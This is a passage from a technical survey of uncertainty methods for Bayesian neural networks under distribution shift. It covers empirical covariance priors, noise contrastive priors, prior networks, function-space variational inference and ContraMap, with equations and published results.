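With this prior on the first layer, the convolutional BNN matched or beat MAP on every MNIST-C corruption except impulse noise and an edge-detection filter that reduces digits to outlines. The prior didn't help with Gaussian noise, although EmpCov did. In fully connected networks it helped only with fog and brightness. The experiment shows that a well-chosen prior can remove a specific weakness, but the researchers designed this one after seeing which corruptions the BNN handled poorly. It would also be a poor choice where absolute brightness matters, such as in telling day from night.

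### Why ensembles and crude approximations escape

Deep ensembles avoid the problem because each member is roughly a MAP solution. The penalty on large weights pushes weights that the training data don't constrain towards zero, and averaging the members doesn't change this. Even without the penalty, these weights usually stay small, because networks usually start training with small weights and gradient descent never moves a weight that has no effect on the loss. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues confirmed that networks trained without the penalty were still reasonably robust, and that larger starting weights made a fully connected network less robust to most corruptions.

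Two other popular methods stay close to MAP in a similar way. SWAG fits a Gaussian to the weights from the last stages of ordinary training, when the penalty has already shrunk the weights that the data don't constrain. Monte Carlo dropout trains a single network and randomly switches off units at test time, which doesn't make the network sensitive to an input it ignores.

Mean-field variational inference avoids this failure for a different reason. As in the two-weight example earlier, it is badly overconfident in directions that the data leave unconstrained, and this error keeps the weights from varying randomly in those directions. This doesn't help with single dead pixels, because a method that treats each weight separately can still match the prior for the weights attached to them. A Gaussian approximation with a full covariance matrix wouldn't limit this randomness at all.

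The theory therefore predicts that mean-field inference should fall between MAP and HMC when noise lights up dead pixels. This is what happened with the fully connected network on MNIST:

| Test images | MAP | Mean-field | HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.5% | 97.9% | 98.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6% | 62.5% | 43.2% |
| Motion blur | 86.7% | 82.2% | 82.1% |
| Changed size | 77.6% | 70.5% | 69.5% |
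| Brightness | 50.6% | 68.9% | 22.3% |
| Stripes | 34.1% | 47.7% | 34.8% |

The brightness and stripe results fit this explanation less well. Mean-field inference beat MAP on both by more than 13 points, so it must have some other advantage there.

This kind of robustness makes some changes in the input harder to detect. The members of an ensemble all have weights near zero in the unconstrained directions, so their predictions stay stable and still agree when an input changes only in those directions. HMC's random weights make its predictions disagree in that case, which may be one reason it detects foreign images well. With networks trained on CIFAR-10, Wang and Aitchison measured an AUROC of 0.874 for HMC and 0.788 for an ensemble at detecting images of house numbers, and 0.851 and 0.830 at detecting images from CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 other classes.

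### Independent tests and later remedies

There are few independent tests of EmpCov. Wang and Aitchison compared it with their own method, ShiftMatch, using HMC samples that Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues had released for the convolutional network on MNIST. They judge that EmpCov improves on the Gaussian prior but only matches deep ensembles, which they find disappointing for a method that should benefit from its uncertainty. They also note that EmpCov changes only the input layer, so it may not help with corruptions that are easier to correct in later layers.

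They show that EmpCov is equivalent to preprocessing. Multiplying the inputs by $\Sigma^{1/2}$ and using an isotropic prior gives the same distribution over a first-layer unit's input, apart from the small $\epsilon$ term. In other words, EmpCov dims the directions in which the training images barely vary. ShiftMatch extends this idea to every layer, but it acts only at test time. It subtracts the mean from a batch of test features $H$ and transforms them to

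$$H\,S_{\text{test}}^{-1/2}\,S_{\text{train}}^{1/2}$$

before adding back the training mean. $S_{\text{test}}$ and $S_{\text{train}}$ are the covariances of the features in the test batch and the training set. The first matrix removes the correlations that the corruption produced, and the second restores those from training.

At the highest corruption level on CIFAR-10-C, ShiftMatch raised HMC's accuracy by 24.6 points and a deep ensemble's by 12.4, after which the two performed about equally. HMC's disadvantage disappeared once the corrupted features had the same covariance as the training features, which supports the diagnosis. ShiftMatch also beat EmpCov overall on MNIST-C, but the comparison is uneven because ShiftMatch needs a batch of test images with similar corruption, whereas EmpCov can handle a single image.

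In *Tackling covariate shift with node-based Bayesian neural networks*, Trinh, Heinonen and colleagues (2022) learn a single value for each weight and multiply the signals entering and leaving each hidden unit by random variables. During training, these variables act like mild corruptions of the input, so the network learns to give the right label despite them. Standard variational inference tends to make the variables less random as training proceeds, so the researchers add a term to the objective that rewards randomness. In a demonstration on CIFAR-10, a network that started with about twice as much randomness had a lower NLL on the original images and at every corruption level.

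More recent work has retested the failure but not EmpCov. In *Learning to Explore for Stochastic Gradient MCMC* (2024), HMC again had the worst overall accuracy on CIFAR-10-C. A new sampler whose predictions resembled HMC's was competitive under mild corruption but dropped sharply under heavier corruption, and a deep ensemble beat it at every corruption level. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* tested ensembles of BNNs. These ensembles did better than ordinary ones on out-of-distribution data but worse on in-distribution data once the ensembles were large.

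Like the sparse priors in the previous section, EmpCov can leave a network confidently wrong if an input feature that hardly varied in training turns out to matter. *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (2025) instead uses a prior that depends on the test input and makes the network less certain when that input is far from the training data.

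## Noise contrastive priors

A noise contrastive prior (NCP) makes a network uncertain about inputs just outside the training data, whereas the empirical covariance prior makes it insensitive to directions in which the training inputs hardly vary. *Noise Contrastive Priors for Functional Uncertainty* (Hafner, Tran and colleagues, 2018) adds noise to the training inputs and trains the network to give very uncertain predictions at these noisy inputs. In the paper's experiments, this helped a great deal when the network had few labels, but not when it had the full dataset. The experiments covered only regression problems with at most eight inputs. Other researchers tried noisy images for the same purpose without success.

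### A prior made of artificial data

It is hard to write a prior over weights that means "be unsure about unfamiliar inputs". Hafner and colleagues therefore use a *data prior*, a distribution over pairs of inputs and outputs:

$$p_{\text{prior}}(\tilde x, \tilde y) = p_{\text{prior}}(\tilde x)\; p_{\text{prior}}(\tilde y \mid \tilde x)$$

The first factor should produce inputs outside the training data, and the second should be a wide distribution over outputs. Training the network on input-output pairs drawn from these factors acts as a prior, just as some textbook priors act as extra data. For example, a Beta(3,3) prior on a coin's chance of heads has the same effect on the most probable value as observing two extra heads and two extra tails.

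The difficult part is producing the inputs. Everything outside the training data is an infinite region, and no uniform distribution exists over it. Hafner and colleagues borrow an idea from noise contrastive estimation, which learns the density of a dataset by training a classifier to tell real examples from random noise. The noise stands in for everything that is not data. In an NCP, the stand-ins are training inputs with added noise:

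$$\tilde x = x + \epsilon, \quad \epsilon \sim N(0, \sigma_x^2 I), \qquad \tilde y \sim N(\mu_y, \sigma_y^2)$$

For categorical inputs, one can randomly switch some features to other categories. The noise variance $\sigma_x^2$ sets how far the artificial inputs lie from the real ones, and $\sigma_y^2$ sets how uncertain the network's predictions should be on the artificial inputs.

The mean $\mu_y$ is the default prediction for unfamiliar inputs. It could be zero, but Hafner and colleagues use the label $y$ of the original input so that the network makes sensible guesses near the training data. The result is then not strictly a prior, because it depends on the training labels. This choice can also flatten the predictions. If the inputs have variance 1 and the noise has variance 0.5, a straight line fitted only to the perturbed inputs and their original labels has two-thirds of the true slope.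 Training on the unperturbed examples as well reduces this flattening but may not remove it.

### A training step

In the simpler version, the network has a single setting of its weights $\theta$ and outputs a mean and a variance for each input. One step of training goes as follows:

1. Take a training example $(x, y)$ and compute the negative log-likelihood of $y$.
2. Add random noise to $x$ to get $\tilde x$.
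3. Compute the network's predicted distribution at $\tilde x$.
4. Compute the KL divergence between the wide distribution $N(y, \sigma_y^2)$ and this prediction, and multiply it by a constant $\gamma$.
5. Add the two terms and adjust the weights to reduce the sum.

The loss for one example is therefore

$$-\log p(y \mid x, \theta) + \gamma\, \mathrm{KL}\big[N(y, \sigma_y^2)\,\big\|\,p(\cdot \mid \tilde x, \theta)\big]$$

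This network has only one kind of variance, which has to represent both label noise and model uncertainty. The Bayesian version separates the two by using an approximate posterior $q(\theta)$ over only the last-layer weights that produce the mean $\mu(x)$. The hidden layers and the output that predicts the noise variance $\sigma^2(x)$ have ordinary weights.

The training step changes in two places. Step 1 averages the log-likelihood over $q(\theta)$. Steps 3 and 4 use the distribution of the mean instead of the whole prediction, so the penalty concerns only epistemic uncertainty:

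$$-\mathbb{E}_{q(\theta)}[\log p(y \mid x, \theta)] + \mathrm{KL}\big[N(\mu_\mu, \sigma_\mu^2)\,\big\|\,q(\mu(\tilde x))\big]$$

Here $\mu_\mu$ and $\sigma_\mu^2$ are the chosen mean and variance for unfamiliar inputs. The KL has a simple formula because the mean is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs $h_k$. If the last-layer weights are independent normals with variances $s_k^2$, the epistemic variance is

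$$\mathrm{Var}[\mu(\tilde x)] = \sum_k s_k^2\, h_k(\tilde x)^2$$

Training can raise this variance at $\tilde x$ by making the weights more random, but this also raises it on familiar inputs. A better solution is for the network to learn hidden units that are active far from the training data and nearly inactive near it.

The new penalty replaces the usual penalty on the weights, which is a sum with a separate term for each weight. With separate terms, individual weights can easily revert to their prior and become useless. Hafner and colleagues argue that this is much less likely under an NCP, because the whole prediction would have to revert, which would make the fit to the training data much worse.

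### The direction of the KL divergence

An NCP puts the wide target first in the KL divergence and the network's prediction second, which is the reverse of the order in standard variational inference. For two normal distributions with the same mean, the paper's direction gives

$$\mathrm{KL}\big[N(0,\sigma_p^2)\,\big\|\,N(0,\sigma_q^2)\big] = \log\frac{\sigma_q}{\sigma_p} + \frac{\sigma_p^2}{2\sigma_q^2} - \frac12$$

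where $\sigma_p^2$ is the target variance and $\sigma_q^2$ the network's. With a target of $N(0,1)$:

| Network's prediction | Target first (NCP) | Prediction first |
|---|---|---|
| $N(0, 0.01)$, very overconfident | 47.2 | 1.8 |
| $N(0, 0.25)$, overconfident | 0.81 | 0.32 |
| $N(0, 1)$, correct | 0 | 0 |
| $N(0, 4)$, too uncertain | 0.32 | 0.81 |
| $N(0, 100)$, far too uncertain | 1.8 | 47.2 |

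The NCP direction penalises extreme overconfidence about 26 times as heavily as the other direction and is correspondingly lenient about too much uncertainty, which is sensible for a method meant to prevent overconfidence.

In preliminary experiments, however, Hafner and colleagues found no significant difference between the directions. One possible reason is that the penalty is zero in both directions when the prediction matches the target, so a flexible network could reach the same solution either way. The direction should matter more when the network cannot bring the penalty to zero and still fit the training data. They leave this for further investigation.

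### Is the loss a variational bound?

Hafner and colleagues describe their loss as an approximate variational bound. They start from the usual variational lower bound on $\log p(y \mid x)$ for a single example and replace the KL between weight distributions with a KL between the distributions of the mean output that they produce. The two KLs are equal if each setting of the weights gives a different output, which they acknowledge isn't true of neural networks.

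The gap between the weight KL and the output KL can be large even in the last layer. Suppose the output is $\theta_1 + \theta_2$, each weight has an $N(0,1)$ prior, and the approximate posterior is $N(3,1)$ for $\theta_1$ and $N(-3,1)$ for $\theta_2$. The output then has the distribution $N(0,2)$ under both the prior and the posterior, so the output KL is zero, while the weight KL is 9. The output KL cannot exceed the weight KL, so replacing the weight KL with it can only shrink the penalty, and the result may no longer be a lower bound. The derivation also ends with a KL that has the prediction as its first argument, whereas the training loss has it as the second.

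The derivation also differs from ordinary Bayesian inference by subtracting the KL once for every example, whereas the usual bound subtracts it once for the whole dataset. The NCP penalty therefore doesn't weaken as the dataset grows.

To see what this does on familiar inputs, suppose that the label noise has variance 1, the target epistemic variance is also 1, and the network's mean already matches the target's. Consider an input where perturbed examples are as common as real ones. If the network can choose its epistemic variance $v$ separately at each input, the loss there is, apart from constants,

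$$\frac{v}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\log v + \frac{1}{2v}$$

The minimum is at $v = 0.62$, however many examples the network is trained on. By comparison, the exact epistemic variance in the one-weight model from the first section is about 0.001 after 1,000 observations at $x = 1$. If perturbed examples are a tenth as common as real ones, the minimum falls to 0.27. Where there are no real examples, it rises to 1. The network is therefore most uncertain outside the data, as intended, but it also keeps some artificial uncertainty within the data.

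An NCP is better described as a penalty that encodes a belief about unfamiliar inputs than as a prior that Bayes' rule combines with the data. It may still be a good method, but only experiments can show that.

### Classifying inputs as out-of-distribution

Hafner and colleagues also describe a variant without any distribution over weights. The network has an extra output $\pi(x)$, the probability that $x$ is OOD. Its prediction is a mixture that gives weight $1 - \pi(x)$ to the network's own normal distribution and weight $\pi(x)$ to a fixed wide one. Training treats every real input as familiar and every perturbed input as OOD:

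$$-\log N\big(y \mid \mu(x), \sigma^2(x)\big) - \log\big(1 - \pi(x)\big) - \log \pi(\tilde x)$$

This is closer to the original noise contrastive estimation, because the network really does learn to tell data from noise. If real inputs have density $p$ and perturbed inputs have density $r$, the best possible classifier is

$$\pi(x) = \frac{r(x)}{p(x) + r(x)}$$

For a single input drawn from $N(0,1)$, this gives:

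| Input | $\pi$ with noise variance 0.1 | $\pi$ with noise variance 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.98 |

Even the most typical input gets a probability of almost one half, because many perturbed inputs fall in the middle of the data. The output is therefore more useful for ranking inputs than as a literal probability. Larger noise separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs more clearly in this example.

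### Does uncertainty spread from the edge of the data?

Perturbed inputs cover only a thin region around the training data, so Hafner and colleagues rely on the hypothesis that high uncertainty in this region will extend to all inputs beyond it.

The loss doesn't guarantee that uncertainty spreads beyond the perturbed inputs. That depends on which solution training finds. Suppose that all training inputs lie below 1.2 and most perturbed inputs above 1.2 lie near 1.5. A hidden unit that is zero up to 1.2 and then keeps rising would make the network uncertain at 1.5 and even more uncertain at 5. A unit that peaks at 1.5 and returns to zero at 1.8 could satisfy the penalty equally well but would add no uncertainty at 5.

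Far from the data, each hidden unit in a network of rectified linear units changes linearly along any straight line. In regression, the epistemic variance of the Bayesian version therefore usually grows with the square of the distance. In classification, the same linear growth makes the network more confident. If the scores of two classes differ by 0.1 for each unit of distance, the network's confidence is 73% at distance 10 and 99.995% at distance 100.

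Hafner and colleagues cite a classification experiment to support their hypothesis. In *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2017), Lee, Lee and colleagues trained a network to separate two clusters of points in a plane and to be unsure about 100 outliers. When they spread the outliers over a square reaching 50 units from the centre in each direction, the network remained overconfident near the clusters. When they kept the outliers within 20 units, it was confident only near the clusters and unsure elsewhere in the larger square.

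A similar experiment in *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection* (Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues, 2019) gave a different result. It also used two clusters and a network of the same size, but placed the outliers close to the clusters, and the network was then highly confident about many points far away. Changing the number of hidden units or the input dimension gave similar results. The overconfidence was less extreme with sigmoid units, whose outputs are bounded. It disappeared when Vernekar and colleagues spread the training outliers over the whole square.

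They recommend giving outliers their own class. A network with this "reject" class rejected distant points even when the training outliers lay close to the clusters. This favours the OOD-classifier variant of NCP, which also has a separate output for unfamiliar inputs. Its score only has to keep rising beyond the edge of the data, although the loss does not ensure this.

Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2023), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, build this behaviour into the network. They add an extra class whose score must eventually exceed all the others as the input moves away from the training data, and prove that this prevents arbitrarily high confidence far from that data.

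The hypothesis has better support in regression. In *Robust uncertainty estimates with out-of-distribution pseudo-inputs training*, Segonne, Zainchkovskyy and Hauberg (2022) trained networks to predict a wide distribution of noise levels on artificial inputs. They measured the KL divergence from this target on OOD inputs, where lower is better.

| Artificial inputs during training | Power plant data | White wine data |
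|---|---|---|
| None | 0.655 | 1.719 |
| Near the edge of the data | 0.019 | 0.072 |
| Far away | 0.023 | 0.941 |

Inputs near the edge worked best on both datasets, by a large margin on the wine data. The method is not an NCP. It trains the predicted variance separately from the mean, and it finds the edge by estimating the density of the training inputs and moving points towards lower density. Segonne and colleagues first planned to add Gaussian noise, as an NCP does, but found that many of the resulting inputs were not really OOD and the network became too uncertain. Measured by their variational objective, the density-based inputs did better than Gaussian noise on eight of twelve datasets.

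### Learning from a few chosen labels

Hafner and colleagues mainly tested NCPs in active learning, in which an algorithm repeatedly selects the examples that people should label next. Good uncertainty estimates are useful here because a label teaches the network most where its epistemic uncertainty is high and the noise is low. The probability of selecting an input was proportional to

$$\left(1 + \frac{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(x)]}{\sigma^2(x)}\right)^2$$

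An input whose epistemic variance is three times its noise variance is therefore 16 times as likely to be selected as one with no epistemic uncertainty. The OOD-classifier variant used $\pi(x)$ for selection instead.

They compared four models: an ordinary network that predicts a mean and a variance, a BNN with a normal prior on its last-layer weights, the same BNN with an NCP, and the OOD classifier.

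The toy task was to learn a gently sloping sine wave whose noise increases with the input. Labels were available only in two bands, and the test points included the regions outside them. Training began with ten labels and added one every 1,000 epochs. Over 20 random seeds, the two models without an NCP, an ordinary BNN and an ordinary network, overfitted early, while the test error and NLL of the NCP models fell as labels were added. The ordinary BNN's final NLL averaged about 10. The ordinary network's averaged about 130 million because the network was extremely confident in wrong predictions.

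The larger task was to predict flight delays in minutes from eight features of each flight. The 100,000 test flights came from a later period than the 700,000 training flights, so the test set had a mild natural shift. The networks started with ten labels and got ten more every 50 epochs. Over ten runs, the two BNNs had similar NLLs on the flights whose labels they had seen. On the test flights, the NLL of the models without an NCP kept getting worse, while both NCP models did much better. The BNN with an NCP also had the lowest RMSE.

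These gains are large, but each model selected its own training examples, so an NCP model may have done better because it made better use of its labels or because it selected more informative examples. Training the models on the same labeled examples would separate the two effects.

### No gain on the full flight data

Hafner and colleagues then trained larger networks on all 700,000 flights and tested them on the later ones.

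| Model | NLL | RMSE in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier published result | 4.89 | 26.57 |
| BNN without NCP | 4.38 | 24.59 |
| BNN with NCP | 4.38 | 24.71 |
| OOD classifier with NCP | 4.38 | 24.68 |

All three networks improved on earlier results, but the one without an NCP had the lowest error, so the improvement came from the networks rather than the prior. Hafner and colleagues present this experiment as evidence that the method scales, and note that uncertainty estimates matter little when a large dataset resembles the test data.

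It also helps explain the gains in active learning. Both experiments used the same later test period, but the NCP helped only when labels were scarce. It probably helped because most flights were unlike the few the network had trained on, rather than because the test flights came from a later period. The flight data are therefore good evidence that the NCP helps with small training sets, but only weak evidence that it helps under distribution shift.

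### How much noise to add

The size of the noise, like the scale of other priors, is hard to tune on familiar data. Hafner and colleagues repeated the active-learning experiments using normal and uniform noise with variances from 0.1 to 1.0, with five seeds per setting.

On the flight data, the NCP reduced the BNN's error at every noise size and gave the best NLL at all sizes below 0.6. For the OOD classifier, smaller noise improved the NLL but worsened the point predictions, probably because more of the perturbed inputs overlapped with real ones. On the toy task, the BNN did consistently well at noise variances of 0.3 and above, and the OOD classifier did so at 0.1 and above.

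This shows that the amount of noise isn't critical for problems with few inputs, but it doesn't show that random noise is the right kind of change to train on.

### Independent comparisons

*Deeper Connections between Neural Networks and Gaussian Processes Speed-up Active Learning* (Tsymbalov, Makarychev and colleagues, 2019) trained networks with the NCP loss on 50,000 flights and tested them on flights from the following month. It compared selecting new examples by the network's own uncertainty with selecting them by a Gaussian process fitted to the network's random outputs. The Gaussian process accounts for which examples already have labels, so it avoids selecting many similar ones. Selecting with the Gaussian process gave a much higher error at first, but it became the best method at around the 300th round of selection. These results, which are medians over 25 runs and cover only RMSE,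 suggest that an NCP's uncertainty is useful early on but isn't the best way to select examples in the long run.

Segonne and colleagues ran a broader comparison on twelve standard regression datasets. They also made a shifted version of each by sorting the examples by one input and moving the middle third to the test set, so the network had to predict across a gap. Among nine methods, NCP did not have the lowest RMSE on any of the 24 tasks, and it had the best likelihood on two, both shifted. They conclude that an NCP improves uncertainty but distorts the mean prediction, because the same penalty affects both.

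Their full results make this count hard to trust. On red wine ratings, the RMSE was 0.01 standard deviations for the BNN without an NCP, 0.10 for the BNN with one, and between 0.76 and 1.13 for the other seven methods. Nobody can predict subjective wine ratings that accurately, so there was probably an error in the experiment. Both BNNs also have implausibly low errors on three other datasets, and all eight tasks on which the BNN without an NCP had the lowest RMSE come from these four datasets. Results for both BNNs are missing on another three datasets.

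The remaining five datasets show a more interesting pattern. The table gives the NLL on the original and then on the shifted version.

| Dataset | BNN without NCP | BNN with NCP | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston (house prices) | 248 → 428 | 1.39 → 3.83 | 0.68 → 0.79 |
| Kin8nm (robot arm) | 0.16 → 0.26 | 0.68 → 0.68 | 0.65 → 0.65 |
| Protein | 0.96 → 1.21 | 1.02 → 1.16 | 1.05 → 1.21 |
| Superconductivity | 0.04 → 2.87 | 0.20 → 0.72 | 0.68 → 0.90 |
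| Yacht | −1.57 → 11.6 | −0.63 → −0.41 | 0.58 → 0.58 |

Adding an NCP worsened the NLL on four of the five original datasets but improved it on four of the five shifted ones, as expected from a prior that makes a network's predictions less certain outside its training data. The NCP network had a better NLL than the deep ensemble on three of the shifted datasets, but its RMSE was higher than the ensemble's on all five datasets, with and without the shift, which fits the complaint about distorted means.

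These are the most direct results on NCPs under shift, but they are not very reliable. The BNN without an NCP varied enormously between runs on Boston, Superconductivity and Yacht, and the same experiments produced the impossible wine results.

### Noise in images

The evidence so far comes from tabular datasets with at most 81 inputs, the number in the superconductivity data. Even a small MNIST image has 784 pixels, and random noise in that many dimensions may not resemble any shift that a network will encounter.

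The brightness corruption in MNIST-C, for example, adds 1.44 to the average pixel, which moves an image a distance of $1.44 \times \sqrt{784} \approx 40$, all in one direction. Independent noise with variance 0.5 on every pixel moves an image about 20, but spreads the movement over all 784 directions. Its standard deviation in the brightness direction is only 0.7, so the same change in brightness would require a draw 57 standard deviations from the mean, and the perturbed images would practically never include a digit brightened this much.

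Noise is also easy to detect because it makes neighbouring pixels differ. A network can recognise perturbed images by this speckle and become uncertain only when speckle is present. It can then remain confident about a clean photograph of an unknown object, which has no speckle.

This seems to be what happened when Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, tried noisy images as training outliers, citing Hafner and colleagues. The classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting new kinds of OOD images. Real photographs worked much better. Using a large, varied collection of them as outliers when training a CIFAR-10 classifier raised its average AUROC from 0.893 to 0.978.

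Real images also need to be varied. When Lee and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to give uncertain predictions on photographs of house numbers, its AUROC on house numbers rose from 0.466 to 0.999. Its AUROC fell from 0.407 to 0.348 on photographs of scenes, which it had not seen in training.

The failure of noisy images counts against the simplest form of NCP, but Hendrycks and colleagues used an ordinary classifier rather than a Bayesian output layer. Hafner and colleagues suggested that image classification might need correlated noise, such as mixup, which blends pairs of training images, but they didn't test this.

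Training on unfamiliar inputs can still help BNN classifiers. In *Being a Bit Frequentist Improves Bayesian Neural Networks*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2021) suspected that BNNs were worse than other methods at OOD detection because their training never included OOD data. They tried four ways of including it, and the resulting BNNs were competitive with recent non-Bayesian methods. Other approaches, including prior networks and function-space variational inference, also specify what a network should predict at chosen inputs, but they choose the inputs and define the target differently.

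## Other priors set through inputs outside the training data

Noise contrastive priors use perturbed training inputs to train a network where to be uncertain. Prior networks, function-space variational inference and ContraMap use inputs from elsewhere, such as another dataset, synthetic images or random locations on a map. These methods can work very well when the unfamiliar inputs that the network receives after training resemble the chosen ones. But in the few experiments that vary the choice of inputs, the results depend heavily on it.

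### Prior networks

If a classifier gives three classes a probability of 1/3 each, the input may be ambiguous, or the network may know nothing about it. Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, separate these cases by training the network to output a distribution $p(\mu \mid x)$ over class probabilities. They use a Dirichlet distribution with a separate positive number $\alpha_c$, called a concentration, for each class:

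$$ \mathbb{E}[\mu_c] = \frac{\alpha_c}{\alpha_0}, \qquad \alpha_0 = \sum_c \alpha_c$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the probability of class $c$. A larger total $\alpha_0$ means the network is more certain about the class probabilities. The last column below gives the differential entropy, which measures how spread out the Dirichlet is and can be negative.

| Input | Concentrations | Mean probabilities | Standard deviation of $\mu_1$ | Differential entropy |
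|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly class 1 | 100, 1, 1 | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01 | −7.3 |
| Familiar but ambiguous | 100, 100, 100 | 1/3 each | 0.03 | −4.5 |
| Unfamiliar | 1, 1, 1 | 1/3 each | 0.24 | −0.7 |

The network's Dirichlet for the ambiguous input is tightly concentrated around equal class probabilities. For the unfamiliar input it is flat, so every set of class probabilities is equally likely. In three out of four draws from this flat Dirichlet, one class gets more than half of the probability.

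The "prior" in the name is this Dirichlet, the standard Bayesian prior for class probabilities. The network predicts it for each input, and it is not a prior over the weights. Malinin and Gales note that one could also put a distribution over the weights, but they use a single setting of them. A prior network is therefore an ordinary network that imitates the disagreement among a good BNN's predictions.

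Training minimises the sum of two average KL divergences:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\mathrm{Dir}(\hat\alpha)\,\big\|\,p(\mu \mid x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\mathrm{Dir}(1,\dots,1)\,\big\|\,p(\mu \mid x)\big]$$

On training examples, the target $\mathrm{Dir}(\hat\alpha)$ is concentrated on the correct class. On the chosen outside examples, the target is flat.

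To show why the extra output matters, Malinin and Gales added strong noise to MNIST digits during both training and testing, which made the classes hard to tell apart. They then tested how well the network detected OMNIGLOT images, which show handwritten characters from many alphabets. The noise lowered the AUROC from 1.000 to 0.518 when they used the entropy of the mean class probabilities, but only to 0.998 when they used the differential entropy.

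The direction of the KL divergence matters here, although it made no measurable difference for noise contrastive priors. Suppose that an ambiguous kind of input gets each of three labels equally often, and that the target concentrations are 101 for the labelled class and 1 for the others. With the target first, as in the loss above, the best single Dirichlet has concentrations of about 0.22 each. Their total is lower than the flat Dirichlet's, so an ambiguous but familiar input can look less familiar than a foreign one. With the network's prediction first, the best concentrations are the average of the targets, about 34 each, as intended. In *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks* (Malinin and Gales, 2019), this change cut the error on CIFAR-10 from 14.7% to 7.5%, compared with 8.0% for an ordinary network.

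In the 2018 experiments, a prior network trained on CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as the outside data, had an AUROC of 0.985 on house numbers, compared with 0.908 for an ordinary network. The gain was smaller on TinyImageNet, a set of photographs of objects (0.946 compared with 0.887).

Malinin and Gales also tested their digit network on SEMEION, a collection of handwritten digits that differs from MNIST mainly in having no margin around the digits. The network flagged these images as out-of-distribution with an AUROC of 0.997. Whether this is a success is debatable, because the images show the same ten digits the network had learned to classify, and a user might prefer it to classify them.

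### Function-space variational inference

Function-space variational inference (FSVI) does use a distribution over the weights. Rudner, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, keep the mean-field approximation but replace its penalty on the weights with a penalty on the network's outputs. Writing $f(X)$ for the outputs at a finite set of inputs $X$, the objective to maximise is

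$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[\log p(D \mid w)] - \sup_X\, \mathrm{KL}\big[q(f(X))\,\big\|\,p(f(X))\big]$$

Here $\sup$ is the largest value over all finite sets of inputs. The prior $p(f(X))$ comes from drawing the weights of the same network from an isotropic Gaussian. Rudner and colleagues choose this Gaussian so that the network's predictions are very uncertain at the inputs where they apply the penalty.

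Nobody can compute this objective exactly, because a deep network turns normally distributed weights into outputs with no simple distribution. FSVI therefore replaces the network with a straight-line approximation around the mean weights $m$:

$$f(x; w) \approx f(x; m) + J(x)(w - m)$$

$J(x)$ contains the slope of each output with respect to each weight. If the weights have covariance $S$, the approximate outputs are normal with mean $f(x; m)$ and covariance $J(x)\,S\,J(x)^\top$, and the KL divergence between two normal distributions has a simple formula. To save computation, Rudner and colleagues apply this formula only to the last layer's weights and use one random draw for the weights in the other layers. They make predictions with the original network.

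The approximation is most accurate when the weights vary little. For example, suppose a network has one weight $w$, with mean 1, and computes $w^2x$. At $x = 1$ the slope with respect to $w$ is 2, so a weight variance of 0.01 gives an approximate output variance of 0.04, which is almost exactly right. With a weight variance of 1, the approximation gives 4, but the true value is 6. This is a slight weakness for a method that relies on a prior with very uncertain predictions.

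The supremum also can't be computed exactly, because there are infinitely many sets of inputs. At each training step, FSVI draws a few sets of "context points" and uses the largest KL divergence it finds on any of these sets. This can only underestimate the supremum, so the penalty is too weak in principle. In practice, the network learns to match the prior where the context points tend to fall.

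For CIFAR-10, Rudner and colleagues took context points either from random single-colour images based on the training data or from CIFAR-100. They tested for shift with mildly corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs and with images of house numbers.

| Method | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, corrupted | AUROC, house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP | 93.2% | 78.9% | 0.947 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 90.0% | 79.4% | 0.921 |
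| FSVI, single-colour images | 93.4% | 80.8% | 0.948 |
| FSVI, CIFAR-100 | 93.6% | 81.2% | 0.981 |
| Deep ensemble | 95.1% | 81.2% | 0.980 |

FSVI was no better than MAP at detecting house numbers when the context points were single-colour images, but a single FSVI network matched the ensemble when they came from CIFAR-100. The context points made little difference to accuracy on corrupted photographs, where FSVI's lead over MAP was small compared with the variation between runs.

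A test on retina scans is closer to real use. The networks learned to detect a diabetic eye disease in scans from patients in the United States, and the shifted test used scans from India, taken with cheaper but more modern equipment. If a network's uncertainty estimates are useful, referring its least certain scans to a doctor should make it more accurate on the rest. The table gives accuracy before and after referring 70% of the scans.

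| Method | Familiar scans | Shifted scans |
|---|---|---|
| MAP | 88.6% → 96.5% | 86.2% → 85.4% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 85.7% → 95.9% | 84.1% → 92.7% |
| FSVI | 89.8% → 97.2% | 87.6% → 89.8% |
| Ensemble of three | 90.3% → 97.9% | 87.5% → 90.1% |

FSVI was slightly more accurate than the other methods on the full set of shifted scans. But referral helped FSVI much less on these scans than on familiar ones, and it helped plain mean-field inference, which needs no context points, far more. So the function-space penalty did not give the most useful uncertainty under this shift.

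### ContraMap

Inputs outside the training data are easiest to choose when the input space is small enough to cover, as in a robot's map, where the inputs are locations in two or three dimensions. In the simplest case, the robot predicts whether each location is occupied. *ContraMap* (Le and Zhi, 2026) measures how close a location is to each of several thousand reference points and passes the results to a simple classifier. It adds an "uncertain" class and trains it on random locations spread evenly over the map.

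Let $p(x)$ be the density of the robot's observations, $u$ the constant density of the random locations, and $\rho$ the number of random locations per observation. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a point at $x$ is one of the random ones is

$$P(\text{uncertain} \mid x) = \frac{\rho u}{p(x) + \rho u}$$

A flexible, well-trained classifier approximates this probability. As $p(x)$ falls, the denominator shrinks and the numerator stays the same, so the probability rises and reaches 1 where there are no observations. The formula is the same as for the OOD classifier with a noise contrastive prior, except that uniform noise replaces the perturbed inputs.

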